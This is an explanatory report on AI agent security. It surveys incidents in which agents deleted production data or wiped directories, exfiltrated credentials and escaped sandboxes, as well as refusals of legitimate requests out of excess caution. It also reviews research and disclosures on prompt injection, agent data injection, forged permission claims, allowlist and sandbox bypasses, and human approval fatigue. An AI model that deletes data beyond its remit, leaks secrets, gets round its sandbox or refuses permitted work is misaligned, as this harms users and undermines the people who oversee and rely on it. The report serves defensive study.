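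Whether a confirmation step prevents damage also depends on what the person is shown. The request to Railway identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, and someone who believed the agent was working in staging might have approved it. The other developer had asked for a new mirror and would probably have approved a script to delete the old one. A preview showing a count of 55,550 files would have been more alarming, especially to someone who knew the mirror held only about 7,300.

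### Making actions reversible

A harness or a hosting company can also make actions reversible, so that a bad command does less damage if it gets through. It can take snapshots, which are copies of the data at a particular moment, or delay deletion by hiding the data and erasing it only after a set time. These measures don't need a rule that distinguishes right deletions from wrong ones, which is a great advantage when the wrong ones look valid.

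An undo feature, like a reference monitor, has to cover every route to the action. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but not one made through its API. The gap affected people as well as agents. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a user reported deleting the wrong production volume on 13 April, 11 days before the incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups.

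The agent also mustn't be able to destroy what is needed for recovery. The other developer's project history was in a folder that the script could reach, so it was damaged along with the files. An agent with a token for a whole account might also be able to delete the backups or turn off the delay. Keeping copies under a separate account that the agent can't access prevents this.

Restoring the data with ordinary software is also safer than leaving it to the agent, since the agent's repair is another series of commands that can go wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error.

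Even a good undo feature works only if someone notices the mistake in time. People notice an empty database quickly, but if the assistant cancels the rent payment on a Friday evening, a 48-hour delay could expire before the bookkeeper is back at work. A snapshot also leaves out any changes made since it was taken. PocketOS would have lost three months of bookings if Railway hadn't recovered its data.

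Some effects can't be undone. The bookkeeper can set up the standing order again, but if the assistant emails the payroll to Alder, the bookkeeper can't make Alder forget it. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar leak with no attacker. A user asks an agent to start a project by copying a configuration file from another one, and later asks it to publish the whole project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The configuration file contains a private key for an online service, so the agent publishes the key too. The researchers observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku.

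Deleting the published project doesn't remove copies that other people have made. The user can cancel the key and get a new one, which prevents further misuse, but nobody can replace a leaked salary or medical record. A delay still helps if it comes before the disclosure, for example if the system holds an email for ten minutes before sending it.

Preventing the leak is difficult because both steps are reasonable on their own. Adam and colleagues argue that a fixed rule could stop it only by imposing a broad restriction, such as blocking all network access, which users would soon turn off. A system that uses data labels could refuse to publish any project containing the key, but only if someone had correctly labelled the key as secret.

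Tools can leak data too. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool that writes a file, as its description states, but also records the file's size in a usage log. Their design analyses each tool's code in advance to find such effects, then restricts them with small sandboxes inside the tool. They have run only preliminary experiments so far.

### What nobody has measured

Incident reports show that this sort of damage happens, but not how often. People are much more likely to write about a wiped drive than about a deletion that a permission blocked, and nobody knows how many tasks agents completed safely. The reports also vary in quality. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user reports losing 700 GB after asking Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project folder. Another post describes a user who had moved several Windows folders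 to a second drive and lost about 240 GB. Neither loss has independent confirmation.

Incident databases collect reports of such cases but don't necessarily correct errors in them. The AI Incident Database records that Railway helped recover the PocketOS data. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* states that the agent deleted all the backups, which conflicts with Railway's account.

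Few controlled experiments have measured how far narrower permissions reduce accidental damage. StateMirror's tests measured time, tokens and completed tasks, and HALLPERM ran no tools. Qu and colleagues' comparison of Claude Code and OpenHands comes closer, but the two harnesses differ in more than their permissions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of permissions.

A better experiment would give the same agent the same tasks with broad and with narrow permissions, and count the damaged files, the completed tasks and the requests for approval. The experiment would need many runs if damage is rare. Suppose an agent causes serious damage in one task in 1,000, and narrower permissions halve that rate. Researchers would need about 47,000 runs with each set of permissions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. They could use fewer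 runs if they chose tasks that tend to provoke mistakes, as Qu and colleagues did, but the results would apply less well to ordinary work.

A smaller experiment can answer some questions. The bookkeeper's firm can check whether its assistant can cancel a standing order by creating one for a trivial amount and trying to cancel it with the assistant's login. That test would show whether the restriction works, but not how often the assistant would have cancelled the rent payment without it.

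## What harm passes through a sound boundary?

Even if the bookkeeper's firm has tested all its restrictions and they hold, the assistant could still pay a thief. A monitor that checks every call, can't be bypassed, and has no faults in its code may still apply a correct rule to false facts, accept a false claim that somebody approved the payment, or enforce a rule that doesn't match what the bookkeeper wanted.

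### False data

The forged Alder invoice gives a false account number but contains no instruction, so it can get past filters and trained models. It also gets past a rule that allows one payment of £1,840 to Alder, unless the rule specifies where the account number must come from.

Many ordinary requests depend on what the agent reads. In *ARGUS*, Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the example "pay my latest electricity bill", where the agent has to get the amount and the account from the bill. Limiting the agent to the tools it needs doesn't help, because paying the bill takes the payment tool. The group wrote 40 requests of this kind and attacked each in eight ways. With no defence, 28.8% of the attacks succeeded. Their defence traces each proposed action back to the text that supports it, and tests whether the text it classifies as sound would be enough to support the action. This lowered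 the rate to 3.8%, and the agent still completed 87.5% of its tasks when nobody was attacking. But the defence depends on something in the evidence looking odd, so it may miss a forged invoice that looks like all of Alder's others.

An attacker can also falsify data that the agent has good reason to trust. When the assistant fetches an email, the mail server supplies the sender's address and the sender writes the body, but the model receives both as one piece of text. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can write a body containing text that the model mistakes for data from the server, such as a further email from a trusted address. In this attack, which they call agent data injection, the model continues the task it was given but treats untrusted data as trusted, whereas in an ordinary injection it treats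 the attacker's text as an instruction.

The group demonstrated three types of attack on six real agents:

- Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser, which operate web pages, clicked a button of the attacker's choice, which could be one that buys something.
- Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which write software, ran a stranger's command because it appeared to come from the project's maintainer.
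- The same three coding agents accepted a stranger's code into a project without reviewing it, because a false record showed that the review had already happened.

The first type failed against ChatGPT Atlas, another browsing agent, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't predict. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have acknowledged the reports.

To compare defences, Choi and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on a version of AgentDojo with 935 conventional injections and 108 data injections. The conventional ones succeeded at most 0.7% of the time with any defence, and 0.2% with none. The data injections did much better:

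| Defence | Successful data injections |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, a filter for injected text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck, a model that judges whether actions fit the request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT, which plans before it reads | 40.7% |
| Random markers in the names of data fields | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| Progent, which enforces rules for tool calls | 22.2% |
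| CaMeL with strict tracking of data and decisions | 0.0% |

GPT-5.2 had evidently learned to ignore planted instructions but not to distinguish a real sender from a fake one. The filter flagged 326 of the conventional injections and none of the data injections. CaMeL's ordinary setting also let 23.1% through, which Choi and colleagues attribute to a bug in its tracking. The strict setting stopped all 108 attempts, though that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, and it reduced utility from 86.5% to 36.5%.

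A fake sender is easier to detect than a fake account number, because the mail server holds the sender's true address. Software can pass that address directly to the monitor without relying on the model to read it. But nothing in the email system holds Alder's true account number. Even with perfect tracking, the firm would learn only that the number came from an email, which is also true of every genuine new supplier's number.

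Having another source to compare with helps an assistant avoid relying on false data. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to report the colour code assigned to an item, or abstain. A false record in a tool result led it to report the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. When the user had announced the records in advance, it gave the wrong code in 117 of 120 trials. In a separate run of 96 trials, the model could check the code against a reliable source. It did so every time and never gave the wrong code. The task was artificial, the prompt invited the model to check, and accepting the only record available is understandable. Still, the result suggests that a firm gains more from giving its assistant a reliable record to consult than from telling it to be suspicious.

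### False claims of permission

A stranger can also lie about what the agent is allowed to do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, describe an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The claim of approval is a statement of fact, and if it is true, the agent should probably act on it. A design that ignores everything in the email would also ignore real approvals.

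Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse such cases with contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on five factors: who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms people share it. A laboratory can properly send a blood test result to the patient's doctor, but not to the patient's employer. They extend the theory to cover any action. On their account, an attacker succeeds by misleading the agent about one of the five factors, most often the sender or the terms.

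The first experiments used 4,200 pairs of business emails addressed to someone with an AI email assistant. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. One email claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, for instance under a company policy. The other said only that an automated reply would be fine, or something similarly neutral.

Two of Meta's injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could barely tell the attack and neutral versions apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured this by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59, so Prompt Guard rated the neutral email as more suspicious slightly more often than not.

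The test was hard for the detectors because the emails contained none of the usual injection wording that detectors are trained to find. The detectors also aren't given the user's request, which determines whether the assistant may reply. A better detector might learn to spot claims of authority, but it still couldn't determine from the email alone which claims were true.

The next experiment compared Llama 3.3 70B with Meta-SecAlign, the version of it trained to ignore planted instructions. The user asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should have sent no replies at all. It sent them this often:

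| Model | Neutral email | Email claiming authority |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 85.1% | 88.2% |

The security training made unauthorised replies much more common and made the model worse at reporting attacks. Neither model sent anything when given 4,300 conventional injections written by people. But when told to flag suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of these injections and Meta-SecAlign flagged 54.6%.

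The false claim of authority explains little of this, since it added only three or four percentage points for either model. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models believe such claims. Mostly, the models went beyond what the user had asked for, and the system prompt somewhat encouraged this by telling them to send emails without asking whenever they judged it appropriate. The results are better evidence that a model can learn to ignore planted instructions without learning the limits of its user's permission.

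Nobody has reported the same test for SecPO, the newer and much stronger training method, and its developers don't claim it would help. Chen and colleagues exclude from their definition of prompt injection cases where the agent must work out from context what to trust, and they count an email from someone the user knows as trusted input.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took 150 scenarios in which the user had authorised only reading, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to an assistant running on the same model. The attacking model knew the assistant's system prompt and could revise each email up to 15 times, in three separate runs. It got an unauthorised reply in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its first email succeeded 61.4% of the time, so revision explains only part of the difference. The most common method was to fake an earlier message from the user.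 The best emails also worked unchanged against other models, with success rates of 63.3% for GPT-5.4, 89.3% for GPT-5.2 and 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

These rates apply to a model that judges for itself whether it has permission. The harness records everything the user typed, so it could have shown that the user never sent the faked message. A monitor that accepts permission only through the user's own channel would have blocked all of these replies, however convincing the email. It would also have blocked replies that a user really had approved in an earlier email.

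In a variant, the attacking model was supposed to use only arguments, such as the harm a delay would cause, and not forge permission. The attack rarely worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that figure with caution because the attacker sometimes broke the rule and claimed that the user had agreed.

Models also misjudged their permissions when nobody was deceiving them. In 300 scenarios, a user let the agent handle one kind of request from a colleague, and the colleague then asked for something else. Seeing a few ordinary requests first made the agent less likely to comply:

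| Model | Complied with no earlier requests | Complied after earlier requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

In each of another 100 scenarios, an email thread contained both a request the agent was allowed to carry out and a request to email an outsider, which it was not allowed to do. GPT-5.2 emailed the outsider in 65% of them, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that external emails needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A rule in code could have enforced the same limit for all three models, but only if someone had anticipated the need for it.

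### When a fraud looks exactly like the real thing

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no agent can avoid all such errors. Suppose an email from Alder's usual address announces that the company has changed banks. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The assistant makes every check available to it. It ends up with some verified facts, such as the address the email came from, and some claims it can't verify, such as the new account number.
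2. Two situations could have produced exactly this information. Alder may really have changed banks, or a thief may have broken into Alder's mailbox.
3. The assistant's decision can depend only on the information it has. It therefore pays the new account with the same probability, q, in both situations.
4. It falls for the fraud at rate q and refuses the legitimate request at rate 1 − q.

```
P(pays the thief) + P(refuses Alder) = q + (1 − q) = 1
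```

At least one of the two error rates must be 50% or more. An assistant that always refuses never pays the thief, but it also never pays Alder at its new bank, while one that always pays will pay the thief too. Choosing at random divides the errors between the two cases. A more intelligent assistant would do no better, because the information it has doesn't distinguish them. The proof would apply equally to a reference monitor or a human clerk.

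*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in practice. It tested ten models on 135 pairs of requests. One request in each pair was authorised and the other was not, but the model received identical text for both. The results imply that the models carried out 61.0% of the authorised requests and 59.9% of the unauthorised ones. The theorem predicts that the two rates will differ only by chance.

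Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove such pairs exist in any particular system. Whether they do depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker can fake, and which standard decides whether an action is appropriate. If the firm phones Alder on a number it already trusts, the two situations no longer look the same and the theorem no longer applies. If the situations look similar but not identical, the two error rates can add up to less than 1.

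Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect identical-looking cases to become more common as agents gain autonomy, because attackers can invent endless situations and each means of verification covers only some of them. This is plausible for an assistant that handles whatever arrives in the inbox. It is less plausible for payments to suppliers, where the main thing to verify is the account number, which the firm can usually do.

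Nor does the theorem determine which error to prefer. As an invented example, suppose a share f of the emails that look like this one are fraudulent. Paying a thief costs £1,840, wrongly refusing Alder costs £50 in delay and embarrassment, and a phone call that settles the matter costs £5 of the bookkeeper's time. The expected costs are

```
always pay:     1,840 × f
always refuse:  50 × (1 − f)
always phone:   5
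```

If the firm can't phone to check, it should pay only when fewer than about 2.6% of these emails are fraudulent. When phoning is possible, it is the cheapest option if between about 0.3% and 90% of them are fraudulent. For decisions like this, the useful response to the theorem is to get more information.

### Turning a request into rules

So far the policy itself has been right. But suppose the bookkeeper writes, "Sort out whatever Alder needs this month." The request might or might not cover a second invoice, a higher price or a change of bank, and the policy has to settle each of these before a monitor can enforce it.

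*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that a policy translated from a request should agree with that request on every decision that could arise. No procedure can fully check this, because the request is ambiguous, so the paper also proposes three more modest goals. Researchers could tie words such as "sensitive" to specific things in the system, restrict the form of requests and policies enough to make checking reliable, and limit how far the two can differ. All three remain open problems, and the policy may also have to change as the task develops.

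*Contextual Agent Security* (2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a model writes a policy for each request and ordinary code enforces it. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation and trusted context, but no untrusted text, so a stranger's email can't influence the policy.

Conseca protects its rules from attackers but not from mistakes by the model that writes them, so the rules may be wrong even if their enforcement is completely predictable. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Conseca's guarantee depends on the rule-writing model being safe, which nobody has shown. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the general approach circular when a model helps write its own restrictions.

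The evidence on that reliability conflicts. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model that translated written policies into code in a single step got 62.5% of the prohibitions wrong. It also left out the relevant condition in 60% of the rules that depended on who owned something, and in 44% of those that depended on its status. In one typical error, a permission for the nurse assigned to a patient became a permission for every nurse. Such rules run without any error message. These figures come from the baseline that the paper's method was meant to beat, so a more careful process would do better. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites similar findings for leading models, which withheld access that a task needed and granted access that it didn't.

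By contrast, *Beyond OAuth* (2026) presents PAuth, which also uses a model to derive rules from a user's request. On 100 fully specified tasks, it allowed every legitimate run without questioning the user and blocked all 634 adversarial calls. In a less precise version of the tasks, 29 left some detail open, and PAuth asked the user about it. PAuth blocks every call that no rule permits, so if the model omits a rule, the user usually gets an unnecessary question.

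The two sets of results are compatible because the texts differed in how much they left to interpretation. "Pay £1,840 to Alder Ltd, account 20418857" is almost a rule already. A policy about assigned nurses makes sense only to someone who knows how the records show assignments. Blocking by default also does not protect against a rule that is too broad, like the one for every nurse.

### Verified senders

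If false claims about senders cause so much trouble, the harness could verify who wrote each text. Siu and colleagues tested how much this helps. In some runs, each tool result carried a label naming its author and stating whether the harness had verified that author. In others, the model received a list of what the user or the document's author was allowed to do. The rates below follow from their results for the ten models:

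| What the model received | Authorised requests carried out | Unauthorised requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 61.0% | 59.9% |
| Author labels | 63.1% | 45.5% |
| List of permissions | 61.0% | 16.7% |
| Both | 62.9% | 14.5% |

Labels identifying who wrote each request helped mostly in the one-third of request pairs where the author determined the right answer. The share of those pairs in which the model got both requests right rose from 6.2% to 49.6%. In the other pairs, the labels made no significant difference, because a verified colleague can still ask for something that isn't permitted. In 25 of 300 runs, some models also believed false labels or permissions that the researchers had written into documents.

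Ordinary code can detect most of the remaining unauthorised calls by looking up permissions in a list, without relying on the model's judgement. Calls are harder to check when permission depends on who wrote the instruction, because the monitor has to identify which text led to the call. That requires tracking data through the model, which reduced utility in Choi and colleagues' measurements.

Even perfect labels would show only where a text came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns against automatically trusting a text because its source has been authenticated. For example, a thief who has broken into Alder's mailbox can send email from Alder's verified address, and an honest clerk at Alder can mistype an account number.

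### Narrower requests and questions to the user

Users can make an agent easier to monitor by asking for less at a time. The Decoder reports that OpenAI advises them to give agents explicit instructions and avoid broad ones such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". PAuth's results support this advice. But a bookkeeper who supplies the payee, account and amount has already done most of the work, and some requests, like the one about the electricity bill, are useful because they leave the details to the agent.

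*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests templates that somebody approves in advance for common kinds of task. The firm could write one for paying suppliers that takes the account from the supplier records and allows one payment per invoice. The firm would then have to make the request exact only once, when it writes the template, but unusual requests would not fit any template.

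Limits on the size of a loss are easier to write because they work without identifying who is lying. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects customers to lie sometimes, so its software caps what any customer can receive. According to OpenAI, the most effective real attacks on agents increasingly resemble this kind of deception, and detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

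The agent can also ask a person, but this adds protection only if the person knows or finds out something the agent can't. If the bookkeeper sees only the forged invoice and the assistant's summary of it, the impossibility argument applies to the bookkeeper too.

Choi and colleagues found that confirmation requests did little to stop data injection. Claude in Chrome displayed a confirmation request before clicking, but the request didn't identify the button. The coding agents gave reasons for running a command, but those reasons were based on the false data and made the command look reasonable. AlignmentCheck referred 14 of the 108 attacks to a person and gave the right reason for concern in only one. A better request to the bookkeeper would show Alder's old and new account numbers side by side, with the phone number from the supplier records.

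### Better judgement

OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person, but says relying on such a model won't always be feasible or worth the cost. A model can't distinguish two cases that look identical, but it can work out what check would tell them apart and run it before acting.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested recent models on this ability with 100 tasks. Each task had two versions with the same user request but different company records, so that the request was authorised in only one. Some tasks involved a change of payee that needed independent verification. The agent had to find the relevant policy and records itself, and it could read some records only after confirming that it was allowed to.

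GPT 6.2 Astra did best, handling both versions correctly 59.8% of the time, compared with 59.3% for Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini never took a forbidden action such as a payment, but it read protected records too early in 34.3% of the unauthorised cases. GPT was instead too cautious, refusing or putting off 31.8% of the legitimate requests. Scores would probably be higher in ordinary work, because Zhao and Lin chose the tasks partly by how models did on them.

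Across all 11 model configurations, 78.3% of the violations were premature reads, while only 9.3% were bad decisions made after the agent had gathered enough evidence to decide correctly. Zhao and Lin then wrote a separate set of tasks and finalized it before running any model. On the 12 tasks with protected records, four models succeeded between 30.6% and 86.1% of the time. When the prompt listed the checks to make, without revealing their results, success rose to between 97.2% and 100%. The models could apply the rules, but without the list they often didn't anticipate which checks were needed.

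A firm that knows its own procedures can list what the model should verify, or have the harness enforce the order of the checks. An unexpected request won't have a list, so the model has to work out what to verify, which it must learn to do in training. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest training models on pairs of situations that look alike but differ in what the user has permitted, while separate software verifies the claims it can check. Meta-SecAlign's training included nothing like these pairs.

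Training also has to deal with needless refusals, because a monitor can't carry out a call that the model never proposes. Siu and colleagues calculated that if a perfect monitor blocked every unauthorised call in their test, the models would still fail about 37% of the authorised requests. In a sample of 500 such failures, the model had refused 22% of the time simply because the material was sensitive, and 12% of the time because it wrongly believed a permission was missing.

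## Why do boundaries fail in real products?

Even a monitor with good rules and accurate information has to check every action, and in released products it often doesn't. Security researchers have made agents leak files, run strangers' code and change their own permissions, often through a route that nobody had thought to guard.

### Eleven attacks on agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks that researchers published in 2024 and 2025, most of them on commercial products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT. Its table marks which of five security principles each attack violated:

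| Principle | What it requires | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Private data must not reach places where it doesn't belong | 11 | ChatGPT sent private conversations to an attacker's server |
| Least privilege | Each component has only the permissions its task needs | 6 | A testing tool let the coding agent Devin make all its files public |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request | 3 | Copilot searched a user's emails on a stranger's instructions, with no check on the search |
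| Tamper resistance | The agent can't alter the monitor or its rules | 2 | The coding agent Amp could edit its own list of commands that need no approval |
| Human weak links | The design allows for people who misread requests, set rules wrongly or write faulty code | 2 | A trick designed for people got an agent to run a web page's command |

The count of eleven is less informative than it looks. The paper counts accepting instructions from an unknown source as an information-flow failure, so almost any indirect injection would qualify. Ten of the attacks also come from one researcher, Johann Rehberger, whose site Embrace The Red is among the paper's affiliations, and most of them end in a data leak. The marks in the table also involve some judgement. The paper's text mentions a few violations that the table leaves out. Including them would raise the next three counts to seven, four and three,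 but the order would stay the same, with excessive permissions well ahead of missing checks.

Rehberger described the ChatGPT flaw in September 2024. ChatGPT's memory carries information about the user between conversations. In the Mac app, text in a document or web page could plant an instruction in this memory. The app then sent an attacker everything the user typed and every reply, including in later chats.

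OpenAI had released a fix the week before, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. TechSpot called the fix partial because it stopped the app from sending the data out but didn't stop untrusted content from writing to the memory. The attack didn't work on ChatGPT's website, and OpenAI had introduced a check on links and images at the end of 2023. This check therefore probably didn't cover the Mac app. If so, the flaw was also a failure of complete mediation, although the paper doesn't mark it as one.

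The Claude Code flaw came from a list of commands, presumed safe, that the product ran without asking the user. Claude Code asked for approval before running many other commands that could send data to unknown places, but the list included a command for testing network connections that could also carry data to an outside server. An instruction hidden in a code file could therefore make the agent read a password and leak it without any approval request. Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic fixed it by 6 June, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*.

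### Lists that approve too much

Many products let an agent run commands on an allowlist without approval, but they often check only the command's name. The options after the name can completely change what the command does. For the bookkeeper, this would be like approving every use of the payment tool without looking at the account number.

Some seemingly harmless programs, such as those for searching files or tracking changes to code, have options that write files or start other programs. In October 2025, Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* described how the security firm had used this weakness to run its own code through three popular agents. Each attack took a single prompt and triggered no approval request. The firm didn't name the agents because it was still working with their makers on disclosure.

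One of the three products blocked the dangerous options its developers knew about, but missed others. Another used a separate function for each tool, but inserted the model's text where the program could read it as an option. This flaw resembles SQL injection and has a similar remedy, a marker that makes the program treat everything after it as data. The marker doesn't help when the agent needs to use options, and common programs together have hundreds of them. Trail of Bits therefore recommends a sandbox as the main defence, to limit what a bad command can reach.

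Lists of forbidden commands don't do much better. One of the 39 papers reviewed in Rashidi's *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Anthropic acknowledges in its current documentation that a rule forbidding a command matches only the command's text, so it misses the same program invoked in another form. OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)*, part of the threat model for an open-source agent, rates the remaining risk of bypassing the agent's allowlist as "High".

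Lists of approved websites have a similar weakness. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and limited network access. It needs access to Anthropic's service to function. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The network filter checked that the destination was approved, but not whose account would receive the files.

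Anthropic fixed this by rejecting requests that don't carry the session's own login token. It now treats approval of a domain as permission to use everything the domain offers. But the problem has come back in another form. Red Hat's *Claude Code* (2026), a bug report from June, describes a flaw that let data leave Claude Code through Hugging Face's pre-approved domain. The report listed no fixed version when Red Hat last updated it in July.

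### Checks at the wrong moment

A check can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Suppose the assistant compares Alder's account number with the supplier records at 10:00, then fetches the number again at 10:05 to make the payment. If someone changes the record in between, the money goes to an account that nobody checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

An agent may act on a file or web page that has changed since it planned the action. Rashidi reports that on a benchmark of 66 tasks, three defences together lowered the rate of these flaws only from 12% to 8%. Another study found them common in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click. In Jing's design, the executor checks a file by computing its fingerprint just before use. Web pages are harder to check because they belong to someone else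 and may change legitimately from minute to minute.

The gap between approval and use can also last for months. Anthropic points out that a tool hosted on someone else's server can change after the user has approved it. If the bookkeeper approves an invoice-reading service in March, that approval is poor evidence of what the service does in June.

Claude Code sometimes acted before checking for permission. When a user opened a stranger's project, it asked whether to trust the folder, but it had already read the project's settings, which could contain commands to run. Anthropic received three reports of flaws like this between mid-2025 and January 2026, and fixed each by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the settings. Rashidi confirmed two such flaws in Claude Code in the US government's vulnerability database. One ran a stranger's code, and the other could leak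 the user's keys for Anthropic's service.

### Unguarded exits and broad credentials

A sandbox may block direct connections to the internet and still leave an indirect one open. In the incident that reached Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents escaped through a shared service for downloading software packages, which could also carry messages between supposedly separate runs. To close such side channels, developers have to examine everything that two sandboxes share.

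The code that enforces a restriction can also be faulty. Claude Code's network sandbox treated a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic as permission to allow all of it, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. Anthropic fixed this on 26 November 2025. A second bypass had existed since the sandbox's general release on 20 October 2025, and the fix for it reached users on 31 March 2026. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, Anthropic said it had found and fixed the flaw before researchers reported it.

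Broad credentials make all these gaps more damaging, as happened with the token in the PocketOS deletion. During a February 2026 security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but also asked it to send out the login details for a cloud service. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A filter for injected text would not have caught the request, because it came from the user.

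Anthropic concludes that only restrictions on the agent's environment, such as keeping the login details out of its reach, could have stopped this. That is a little too strong, because a model can also learn to refuse to send passwords to strangers. Anthropic has since defined a category of data leaks that the model reviewing Claude Code's actions should never approve. But if the agent can't read a password, nobody has to rely on a model's judgement to protect it. Cowork therefore keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a token limited to one session.

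### Approval out of habit

Many products leave the final decision to a person. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, but they may do so for reasons unrelated to safety.

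An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm to do coding work with Claude Code. During each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate model reviews actions instead of the user. The published totals imply these results:

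| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89.0%. Together they would have blocked 89.6%. People might do better if they received fewer requests, because testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

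The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so developers may be more careful on their own machines. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. Even so, neither point easily explains such a large difference.

People also turn off permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

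OpenAI saw similar behaviour with Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that frequent approval requests push users towards full access or overly broad rules. A boundary that interrupts users too often can therefore protect them less than a looser one they keep switched on.

### How Claude Code and Codex combine their defences

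Both products now combine a sandbox, explicit rules and a second model that reviews actions. The table is based on the companies' current documentation.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Available for shell commands, but the user has to turn it on | On by default |
| Files | Sandboxed commands can change files in the working folder and read most others | Commands can change files in the working folder, except for protected settings and project history |
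| Network | Sandboxed commands can reach approved domains | Off by default |
| Rules | The harness allows a call, asks the user or refuses | The user chooses when Codex must ask, for example before it leaves the sandbox |
| Review by a model | The default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026 | Optional, for actions that would otherwise need a person's approval |

Codex's protected folders would stop an attack like the one on Amp, in which the agent changed its own permissions. The products also differ in what happens when a safeguard fails. By default, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands without its sandbox if the sandbox can't start, Anthropic says. Codex doesn't run an action if its reviewer fails, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

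Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The tools that edit files follow the permission rules instead, and add-ons run directly on the user's computer. A firm that wants all of these inside one boundary has to run the whole product in a container or virtual machine. Anthropic warns that even then, any network access can leak data the agent can read.

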